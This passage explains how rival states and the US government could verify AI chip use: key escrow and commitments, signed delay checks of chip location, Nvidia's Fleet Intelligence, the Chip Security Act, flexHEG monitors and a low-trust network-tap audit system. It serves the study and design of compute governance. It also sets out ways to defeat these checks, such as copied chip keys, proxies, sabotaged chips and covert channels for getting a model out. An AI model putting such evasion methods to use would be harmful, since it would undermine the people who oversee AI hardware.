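The earlier example split the key 7 with the parabola f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x², using remainders after division by 17. To make the shares checkable, A publishes commitments to 7, 3 and 5. Each commitment is the remainder when 8 raised to that number is divided by 103. The remainders of successive powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps, which matches the arithmetic of the shares.

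8⁷ → 72, 8³ → 100, 8⁵ → 14

The second holder has the share f(2) = 16. It calculates 8¹⁶, which leaves a remainder of 13, and compares this with

72 × 100² × 14⁴ → 13

The exponents 1, 2 and 4 in this formula are powers of the holder's number. The results match, so the share lies on the parabola A committed to. If A had sent 15 instead, the holder would have calculated 66 and rejected it. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to work back from 72 to 7.

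The first commitment, 72, is also the public key for the private key 7 in a common type of public-key encryption. B can therefore check whether the logging software at A's sites encrypts with 72. If it does, any three holders with valid shares can open the logs.

Each holder can check only its own share, so B would have to trust the holders' reports of success. **Verifiable encryption** lets B check a sealed deposit without seeing what is inside. A picks a random number r, encrypts r and 7 + r separately for the holders, and publishes 8ʳ. B chooses which of the two encrypted numbers A reveals, then checks r against 8ʳ or 7 + r against 72 × 8ʳ. Either number alone looks random and reveals nothing about the key, but the holders can later decrypt the other one and find 7 by subtraction.

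A can pass this test with a useless deposit only by guessing which number B will choose, and it has an even chance of guessing right. If they repeat the test 40 times with new random numbers, and one good pair is enough to recover the key, A's chance of passing with 40 useless pairs is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

Both methods prove that the escrowed key can decrypt what A encrypted, but not that A encrypted its real records. A could encrypt a fake log with the correct public key, so B would still need attested logging software and would have to accept all the assumptions about chips and attestation keys that come with it.

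**Threshold release** would fix the flaw that made a released Clipper key so powerful, because no investigator would ever receive a complete key. The key holders would decrypt only the log in dispute, such as site 7's for March.

The parties could also require the holders to enter every request in a **public log of accesses** before they act on it. A would then see each time a log was opened, and other states could see how often B asked to open one. But if the holders keep their shares on ordinary computers, three of them can decrypt a log together without making an entry in the public log. To prevent this, each share could be kept inside a device that responds only to requests already in the public log. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how companies already use attested hardware and transparency logs to let customers check the software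 that handles their data. It considers the biggest remaining problem to be the difficulty of auditing the hardware. The holders' devices would have the same problem.

### Publishing hashes instead of depositing keys

A could also keep both its logs and its keys and give B only commitments, by publishing a hash of each record now. If B later asks to see a record, A produces it and B checks that it matches the hash. A cannot alter the record in the meantime without changing the hash. B learns almost nothing from the hash as long as A mixes in a random number, which stops B from testing guesses.

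Shavit built a complete verification scheme on this idea. Signed firmware interrupts each AI chip at random moments and hashes the model weights in its memory. The timing has to be unpredictable, or A could swap in harmless weights just before each interruption. The chip stores the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. A keeps the weights and a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. A gives B only hashes of the transcript.

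Inspectors then pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, A has to supply a transcript that explains it. The two sides examine the transcript on a small cluster that both trust. They don't repeat the whole training run. They take an intermediate version of the model, Wᵢ, repeat the next k steps and compare the result W′ with the version A recorded:

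‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The difference must be smaller than a tolerance ε, which allows for the small variations that chips produce when they repeat a calculation.

B would need to inspect surprisingly few chips. If a fraction q of A's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those has a probability c of holding an incriminating snapshot, then a random sample of n chips catches A with probability

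1 − (1 − qc)ⁿ

Shavit counts only snapshots taken after a run has passed the limit, because A could explain earlier ones by claiming that it stopped at the limit. Suppose one of the 20 sites, with 5 per cent of A's chips, passes 10²⁶ operations and continues for another 290 days. With one snapshot every ten days on average, almost every chip at that site will have at least one by the next quarterly inspection. B has a 90 per cent chance of catching A if it samples about 45 chips over those 290 days. If all 20 sites take part, they go from the limit to twice the limit in about two weeks. Each chip then has only a 77 per cent chance of holding a snapshot, but because every chip is involved, B has a 94 per cent chance of catching A with a sample of two. The quarterly inspection may still come long after A has finished the run, so Shavit suggests setting the inspection threshold well below the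 legal limit to catch violations earlier.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten counted twice that many frontier chips, so the estimate is out of date, but it suggests an organisation of a size that governments know how to run, since the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Much of the design was unfinished in 2023, and Shavit listed the problems left to solve. Researchers had already defeated earlier methods of checking transcripts. A would be a tougher opponent than those methods were designed for, because it knows the true transcript and might spend more on a forgery than on the original training. Until firmware can reliably distinguish AI training from other work, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, which would give A an obvious place to cheat.

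The scheme also depends on the chip maker to sign only firmware that logs accurately, and on inspectors to notice tampering. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's defences, but expected most such attacks to leave damage. TEE.fail extracted keys without opening the processor, which makes that expectation harder to rely on for evidence signed with a chip's key. Hashes that an inspector reads directly from the chip should be safer than signed hashes sent over a network.

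Commitments remove the escrow holder. Only A can open the logs, so an attacker would have to bribe or hack A itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recommends limiting a regulator's powers in a similar way, so that the regulator receives data only when a developer volunteers to prove something.

But A can refuse to open its commitments, or say that a fire destroyed the records. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. How much B learns from a refusal depends on how often an honest A would refuse. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A cheated, and that a cheating A would always refuse. If an honest A would refuse 5 per cent of the time, a refusal raises B's estimate to 69 per cent. If the records contain military secrets and an honest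 A would refuse 30 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 27 per cent. A regulator could fine a company in either case, but a rival state would have to decide on that evidence whether to end an agreement.

| Arrangement | Can A prevent an inspection of its records? | Could outsiders secretly read them? |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes hashes and keeps the records | Yes, by refusing or deleting them | Only by breaking into A's systems |
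| Holders have the key, A has the encrypted records | Yes, by withholding or deleting them | Yes, if enough holders collude and someone copies the records |
| Holders have the key, an outside archive has the encrypted records | No, unless enough holders also refuse | Yes, if enough holders collude and gain access to the archive |

A and B could use both methods for different records. Training transcripts contain most of A's secrets and are large, since each intermediate version of a model can take up terabytes, so A could keep them and publish hashes. A could also encrypt a much smaller log, listing only which chips worked on which run and for how long, send it to the outside archive, and deposit the key with the holders. If A refused to open a transcript, B could still find out how much computation the run had used, provided the logging software had recorded it accurately.

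## What does a check of a chip's location trust?

Location checking is already a product, while key escrow for AI chips is still a proposal. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software identifies a customer's GPUs and reports where they are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use it. The system depends on Nvidia alone for the chips, their keys and the checking service.

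Smuggling created the demand for location checks. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man on charges of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Shipping documents are easy to falsify, so officials want evidence from the chips after delivery. In a location check, the prover is the company running the exported chips, and the verifier is the US Commerce Department.

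### How delay limits distance

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls and that an owner could fake them. The main alternative to GPS is to measure delay. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a nonce over the internet. The chip signs the nonce and returns it, and the server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. A quick reply cannot have come from far away, because no signal travels faster than light.

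In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, the speed used in *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. The signal has to travel out and back, so

maximum distance = (200 km/ms × round-trip time) / 2

A 10 ms round trip means that whatever signed the reply is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China and the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away.

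Real messages follow indirect cables and wait in routers, so a chip is usually much closer than the limit. Its owner can add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot remove the travel time. A distance limit suits export controls, where the verifier only needs to rule out certain countries. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats ruling out countries as a narrower problem than finding a chip's exact position.

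The chip also takes time to sign. If it needs 2 ms and the server makes no allowance for this, a chip whose signal travels 800 km each way gets a limit of 1,000 km instead of 800 km. The extra 200 km would hardly matter in Singapore, but it would in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. Even a chip in the same building as a landmark server there would get a limit of 200 km, which reaches into China. The server could subtract the 2 ms, but the verifier would then have to trust that nobody can sign faster.

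Full attestation reports are much too slow to time this way. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about a second to produce signed evidence from a processor and GPU, and light travels 200,000 km through fibre in that time. The chip could instead prove its identity with a full report, agree on a temporary secret with the server, and use that secret to answer timed challenges quickly. The secret would have to stay inside the chip, because if software on the owner's machine held it, the owner could copy it to a computer next to the landmark server.

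The 200 km figure is an assumption, since radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. Over a direct radio link, a 10 ms round trip would allow a distance of almost 1,500 km. The Singapore result would still hold, but a check close to a border might not.

### Keys, landmark servers and silence

Hoefer (2025) objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that owners can route location pings through proxies, computers that pass on messages for others. This works against ordinary pings because the proxy can answer them itself. If only the chip can sign the reply, the proxy has to forward the challenge and wait for the answer, which makes the chip look farther away.

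The defence fails if the owner has copied the chip's key. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then answer at once for a GPU in Shenzhen. The keys extracted in TEE.fail and in Shen and Qin's work came from Intel and AMD processors. That does not show that anyone can extract an Nvidia GPU's key, but the owner of a smuggled GPU has plenty of time to try.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a key. Their prototype identified previously measured GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests, which are weak evidence of how accurate it would be among millions. A verifier would also need a fingerprint of every chip, taken before export, and a way to check that the owner's machine had not replayed an old measurement.

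The verifier also has to trust the landmark servers. If a server listed in Kuala Lumpur were really in Shenzhen, chips smuggled there would pass the check. A dishonest operator could record shorter times than it measured, or give the chip's owner the nonces in advance so that a computer near the server could return answers the chip had signed earlier. Using several operators would help, and so would having the servers check their distances from one another.

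Landmark servers are cheap compared with the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with H100s used Google's cloud servers, which saves money but requires trusting Google about the servers' locations.

A smuggler's simplest option is to disconnect the chip, so the check works only if the verifier treats a missing reply as suspicious. That is easier for exports than for state B's inspection of state A, because the manufacturer can list every chip it sold and ask about the ones that do not reply. But chips also fail to reply because they are broken, switched off or still in a box. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay checks offer little visibility during shipping and storage.

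If an exporter has sold 50,000 chips and 2 per cent are normally silent in any month, a smuggler could hide several hundred chips among those 1,000 unless someone asked for an explanation of each silent chip. The explanation might be backed by a photograph of a failed GPU, which is easy to fake, or by an inspector's visit, which costs more.

### Comparing pings with inspections

*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides remote location checks into three groups: those that rely on the device's own report, those that infer location from the structure of the network, and those that measure delay. An owner can falsify the device's report fairly easily, and network addresses can mislead when traffic passes through a proxy. Signed delay measurements leave the owner fewer ways to cheat.

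CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a comparison in September 2026 that also covered physical inspections. According to the summary on CSET's *Export Controls* page, pings and inspections are the two best methods, and pings are more cost-effective. The researchers conclude that combining a ping system with a small number of inspections would probably be most effective.

The combination makes sense because an inspector can check whether the chip that answered is there. Suppose the owner of a large site has smuggled out 5 per cent of its chips and left computers with copied keys to answer in their place. An inspector who looks for 59 randomly chosen chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. This works only if the owner does not know the sample in advance and the inspector can recognise a genuine chip without relying on its key, for example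 by markings that are hard to copy.

Video is a cheaper substitute for a visit, but IAPS considers it more vulnerable to staging, including with AI-generated footage. An inspector directing the camera live could ask to see a particular serial number, but would still have to trust that the room on the screen was in the right country.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 mainly as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which collects data from the GPUs and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software monitors metrics including power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth, overheating, errors and configuration, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification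 feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. An Nvidia official told reporters before the launch that the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, TRT World reported.

The software works on three generations of chips but uses cryptographic attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, an auditor would apparently have to rely on unsigned data from the customer's own servers. Even on the newer chips, the location check depends on the timed reply, and Hoefer's objection about proxies applies again if the program on the server sends that reply instead of the GPU. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify location during audits.

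By 30 November 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide, though not all of those chips are Nvidia's.

Nvidia has gradually made the tool less voluntary. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to its chips. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security will use their records in audits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*. Nvidia also promised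 to check customers' sites after delivery. It gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for companies that fail to comply.

### What the auditor and the customer each trust

An American auditor looks at the records to find out whether chips have gone to China. A foreign cloud company looking at the same records wants to keep using its chips without exposing its business to Nvidia or the US government.

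| Trust assumption | Trusted party | Who relies on it | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only genuine chips can sign the replies | Nvidia and the chips' owner | Auditor | Inspectors look for a random sample of chips |
| The landmark servers are in the right places and record true times | Nvidia | Auditor | The Commerce Department runs some of its own |
| The records include every exported chip | Nvidia, its distributors and the owner | Auditor | Compare them with factory and sales records |
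| Nvidia reports signs of smuggling | Nvidia | Auditor | The auditor examines the raw records |
| Nvidia and US officials use the data only for agreed purposes | Nvidia and the US government | Customer | Very little |
| A network fault will not cost the customer its supply of chips | Nvidia and the US government | Customer | An inspection or appeal before any penalty |
| The chip has no hidden way to stop it or read its data | Nvidia | Customer | Partial, through code review and isolation |

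The auditor has one great advantage over state B, because Nvidia is an American company and the government can demand its records or prosecute it for hiding them. But Nvidia earns money from the sales under investigation. In October 2026 it called known smuggling of controlled US products insignificant, according to Infobae, summarising MIT Technology Review. Research by the non-profit C4ADS, cited by Tom's Hardware, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States and Singapore have investigated over possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive said Nvidia had counted all of its GPUs at Megaspeed. An auditor should want to repeat that count without Nvidia's help.

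The foreign customer can read the open-source program before installing it, but cannot inspect Nvidia's cloud service the same way. A competitor could tell from power and utilisation data when a company is training a large model or losing customers. Tom's Hardware says Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. This suggests that customers control some of the sharing, though a company that must provide the data to stay in business has much less control.

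Customers could also buy chips elsewhere. Transformer describes the concern that mandatory tracking might push foreign buyers towards Huawei, although Huawei was far behind American chip makers in quality and scale when the article appeared. For now, the threat of switching seems more useful as a lobbying argument than as an option for a cloud company that needs the best available GPUs.

### The Chip Security Act

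The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would turn location checking from a company's policy into a legal requirement. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported chips, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 that would also make chip makers share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

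By 11 November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, contained the measure. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to include it in the final package, and his was the last agreement needed. Eastland reported that the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century.

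Two related bills had also been included in it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment.

According to Infobae, companies could comply with the Chip Security Act through site inspections or sworn declarations instead of pings. A declaration adds little to the shipping documents that smugglers already falsify, although a false declaration might make prosecution easier. Inspections are more useful, particularly for data centres with no internet connection.

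The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives said in private technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account, and Foster has an interest in the bill's success.

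Nvidia has acknowledged that its Fleet Intelligence software can show which country a chip is in, which makes his account easier to believe. The industry's objection still has some force if "workable" means able to withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip, because no public test has shown that a location check can do this. A check that can't stop a state can still be useful against careless smugglers.

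Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act could be used to reveal that a chip was in China, but not to disable it. A licensing law could create the power to switch chips off, much as Petrie's designs would, and foreign customers would then depend on the US government to keep their computers running.

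### Can Nvidia prove that its chips have no backdoor?

China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia in 2025 whether location features could give the United States secret access to its chips. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Nvidia also has a strong commercial reason to avoid them, because the discovery of one could ruin its business abroad.

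A delay check only requires the chip to sign a number, so it doesn't need a backdoor. The timing shows roughly how far away the chip is without exposing the data it is processing. AI Frontiers reports that critics have compared location checks with the Clipper chip. The comparison is weak because a location check decrypts nothing, but users of both systems have to trust a mechanism that someone else designed and controls.

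The bill offers less reassurance about kill switches than its supporters claim. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the law "as requiring" them. Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and a later law, such as the one Foster plans, could require something similar.

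Attestation cannot settle the dispute either. Suppose Nvidia had written firmware that shuts down a GPU when it receives a secret 128-bit number. A Chinese buyer asks the GPU for an attestation report and compares the firmware's hash with Nvidia's reference value. The two match because Nvidia calculated the reference value from the same firmware that contains the backdoor.

Testing would not help much, since there are 2¹²⁸ possible numbers to try. An independent audit of the source code would make a backdoor in the firmware much harder to hide, but the auditors would have to repeat it for every update and examine the circuits too. Nvidia could not prove its honesty by adding a signature to the report, because it could add the same signature if it were dishonest.

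A buyer worried that an outsider could send the GPUs a secret command can prevent this by keeping them off the internet. But then the GPUs can't receive a landmark server's challenge either, so an American auditor can't tell whether they have been smuggled. The buyer would have to let inspectors into the building to prove that the GPUs were still there.

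## How can rival states verify compute when neither trusts the other's chips?

Nvidia cannot prove to a Chinese buyer that its GPUs contain no hidden switch, and state A cannot prove to state B that nobody has altered the chips in its data centres. Researchers have proposed two ways around this. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a small monitoring device to each AI chip, with a design open enough for both states to accept. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes leaving the AI chips untrusted and checking the data that pass in and out of them.

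### A monitor that both states can inspect

A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip's computations, checks them against agreed rules and signs a statement of the result, such as that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations. The secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor so that A cannot separate them without detection. A's model and data stay inside the enclosure. The states jointly sign any change to the rules.

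The processor can check only work it has access to. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore proposes an "interlock", which puts the processor on the only path for data and instructions to the AI chip. B then needs to know very little about the chip, which helps if A designed it. The interlocks also encrypt the traffic between chips and share the keys only with chips on a declared list. If A declares a training run on 1,000 chips, the other 9,000 at the site cannot read the data they would need to be used in the run.

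Encrypting the fast links between GPUs would use the equivalent of about 3 per cent of an H100's computing capacity, and encrypting traffic to the chip's own memory would use about 11 per cent. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead.

Building the processor into the AI chip would give it the best view but take the longest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari's figures for development and deployment add up to a similar five and a half to eight years. The flexHEG proposal, published in April 2025, set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment. Even if a chip maker had started that month, unmonitored chips would have remained useful for frontier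 work until at least the end of 2028.

A faster option is to replace the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between cloud customers. But GPUs in the same server exchange data over much faster links that bypass the card, so a monitor on the card would miss most of that traffic. The monitor could try to read the GPUs' memory directly, but a skilled attacker might feed it false data in transit.

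### Does the finished chip match the design?

Publishing a design does not rule out a subtle, deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards in this way. They suggest that engineers from rival states design the device together and justify every choice to one another. They also suggest that each side design the enclosure for the other's chips, since each has a strong reason to make it hard to open. Swapping designers would not work for the guarantee processor, because its designer could hide a way to restrict the other side's chips.

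Once A and B agree on a design, they have to make sure the factory follows it. Representatives of both would watch production, and the machines could require their authorisation before making any other design. Finished processors would go to randomly chosen laboratories that the manufacturer does not run. Testers would then examine about one device in 1,000 more closely, feeding it unexpected inputs and trying to break into the enclosure. For some of these devices, they would also photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. Customers would receive a random selection of devices, so A could not arrange to buy a doctored batch.

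An attacker would have to defeat several of these checks at once. But the sample helps only if the examiners can recognise a compromised chip. Aarne and Petrie give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but this is the chance that the sample contains at least one of them.

Recognising a bad chip is an unsolved problem. Harack and colleagues point out that a full examination destroys the chip, so B can never fully examine the chips A uses. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research challenge. Even a perfect comparison might miss some sabotage. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that control how its transistors behave. They added no components and left the layout alone, so a picture of the circuits would still match the design.

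To make sabotage less useful, the device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree, so an attacker would have to compromise two supply chains. Another option is to use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. A useful backdoor is harder to place in an FPGA because the manufacturer does not know which part of the chip will do which job.

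Duplication raises the cost, perhaps from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost in Aarne and Petrie's illustration. Both states also have to trust the enclosure around whatever compares the processors' outputs, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, one made by each side. If the device locks whenever the outputs differ, either side's processor can also stop the chip by giving a wrong answer.

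### Why tamper evidence may be enough

No known enclosure is tamper-proof against a state. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* judges that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though it cannot estimate the cost per device. A more realistic aim is an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or reacts to it.

A reactive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and a battery to keep them working when the power is off. If someone breaks in, it destroys the AI chip, for example by discharging a capacitor through it or igniting a small amount of nanothermite on its surface. The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, which is difficult without openings. A would worry about false alarms destroying chips, since Baker and colleagues put the price of one H100 at about $30,000.

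Tamper evidence can be enough if B only wants to know what A's chips did in the past, because B can stop believing reports from any device with a broken enclosure. If B wants a guarantee about what the chips will do in future, the enclosure has to react to tampering. Otherwise A could break it open, accept that B will find out, and carry on training.

Tamper evidence works by deterrence. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Such an adversary will hold back if

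p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the gain from cheating. If being caught would cost A ten times what it could gain, any chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough. The argument fails if A thinks that finishing first would put it beyond punishment.

Tampering is also harder to hide across many servers. To use a whole site for forbidden training, A would have to open 1,250 server enclosures, and even if its technicians left marks on only one in a hundred, about 12 would be marked. But A could practise secretly on copies of the enclosure, so B should be cautious about assuming any particular failure rate.

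An enclosure around the whole server would also help against attacks like TEE.fail, which reads the connection between the processor and its memory. That connection would be inside the enclosure, so A would have to break in before it could extract a key.

The main weakness is that detection may come too late. If A cheated at all 20 sites at once, B's quarterly inspection might find the broken enclosures long after the model was finished. Cameras would shorten the delay. Tamper evidence also protects secrets poorly, since Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may require compromising only one device.

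### The precedent in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with warheads. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal how the weapon works, which the host country wants to keep secret. If the host supplies the instrument, the inspector has to worry that it is rigged to show a green light for an empty box.

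The usual answer is an information barrier, an instrument that takes the full measurement but displays only a yes or no. Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET analyses radiation data with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect completely. TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

These instruments offer only limited encouragement for AI verification, because they are used to answer one narrow question about a physical object, whereas a guarantee processor has to follow billions of operations and accept new rules over time. According to Cankaya, three decades of research have produced no mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple chips. The working paper therefore advises researchers to give much lower priority to AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust.

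### Following one request through the low-trust system

In Cankaya's system, A and B each trust their own computers and neither has to trust the other's. The only parts both must accept are simple enough to inspect, such as glass fibres and one-way links.

Suppose a user sends a question to a model that A runs on a pod of a few hundred AI chips. The question arrives over an optical cable, and a splitter made of fused glass strands sends a copy of the light to a network tap. The tap cannot distinguish questions from other traffic. It hashes passing data in fixed groups, including the model's answer on the way out. Its circuits only compute these hashes and run no software that an attacker could alter.

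The tap belongs to B, so A will suspect that secrets are hidden in the hashes it sends. A second splitter gives A a copy of everything the tap sends, and A checks the hashes by recalculating them from its own recording of the traffic. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could also hide information. Instead, A and B each record when a hash arrives.

Hidden information could still travel in the brightness or timing of the light. To remove it, A's equipment converts the signal to electricity and then back to light, sending it in batches or at random intervals. A could change the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to B's tap, which compares it with the original.

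A keeps the recorded traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job. B has only the hashes. Weeks later, B picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an audit room inside A's data centre. A must then supply the matching traffic.

The audit room contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each cluster checks that A's data match the hashes, reconstructs the question and answer, and runs the model again. Each then applies whatever test the agreement requires, such as whether the model was on an approved list. If all three produce the same verdict, that verdict leaves the room through the same kind of exit as the hashes. When nothing is wrong, B may learn only which hashes passed.

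Running the model again requires fast AI chips, which B may not trust. B's cluster therefore has a small, simple computer that gives a fast chip the inputs but not the answer A claims to have produced, then compares the chip's answer with A's. Without A's answer, a compromised chip would lack the information needed to fake a match.

The answers have to match exactly, or A could hide information in the differences. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, so A has to record details such as the chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya has shown on a small model that software can reproduce the rounding, but has not yet made the method fast.

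A fails the audit outright if it cannot produce data that match a hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, A may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the three clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. B could program its cluster to disagree on purpose, which would reveal one yes-or-no fact about A's data each time, so the two states need to agree on a limit on disagreements.

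| Part of the system | What B has to believe | What A has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | They cover every link out of the pod and record all the traffic | They send out nothing except hashes |
| Audit room | B's cluster ran the agreed test on the data A had committed to | Nothing leaves except the agreed result |
| Count of chips | No large group of chips operates outside the taps | B will not misuse the list of sites |

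The taps and the audit room both depend on guards, cameras and inspections, because A could run an extra cable around a tap and B's technicians could smuggle out a copy of A's model. Cankaya proposes monitoring everyone who enters, and suggests that A require inspection teams to be made up of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

### Training is harder to check than answering questions

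A and B agreed to limit training, but the system is best suited to inference, the use of a finished model. An inference pod is small, and its questions and answers cross a tapped cable, but a training run can occupy a whole site, with the chips exchanging most of their data with one another. B could tap those internal links, but they carry so much data that B would probably have to record only random samples. Engineers have not yet shown that simple splitters work reliably at those data rates.

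B could instead treat the whole site as one unit and tap only the cables that leave it. It would then have to rule out a secret training run alongside the declared work. Cankaya suggests comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. B could also fill the chips' spare memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and check that the data are still there. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its disks hours, so B could not do this constantly.

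A would also need to get a secretly trained model out of the building. If every cable is tapped, it might try radio signals, sound or fluctuations on the power lines. Cankaya considers keeping such channels below kilobits per second much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to transmit.

The same channel could carry about 60 tokens of text a second, assuming 16 bits per token. A could keep the secret model inside and smuggle out its answers. That rate might be enough for planning a military operation, but it is far too low for a commercial service. Cankaya leaves open how much hidden work such small channels would allow.

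The audit room has to meet a stricter standard because B's programmable computers handle A's models and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might need only three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a data centre, but 20 sites would need 20 rooms unless A moved its secrets to a shared one.

### How close is the low-trust system to working?

Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has built the system, so these design requirements are untested.

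Many of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, and the Frankfurt exchange had 60 devices to copy and record its traffic. But the design also needs an "active warden", which removes messages hidden in the headers and timing of network traffic. Researchers have built one from a programmable switch, but Cankaya would prefer one built from fixed circuits, which nobody has made. It is also unclear how to install and power the taps without giving one side a chance to interfere.

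Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the audit room. A's own computers would prove that a model produced a particular answer, without B's computers ever handling A's data. One research system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya applies this to a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, the same size as A's. With 100 GPUs making proofs, A could produce about 11,000 a day. If all of them passed, B could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules.

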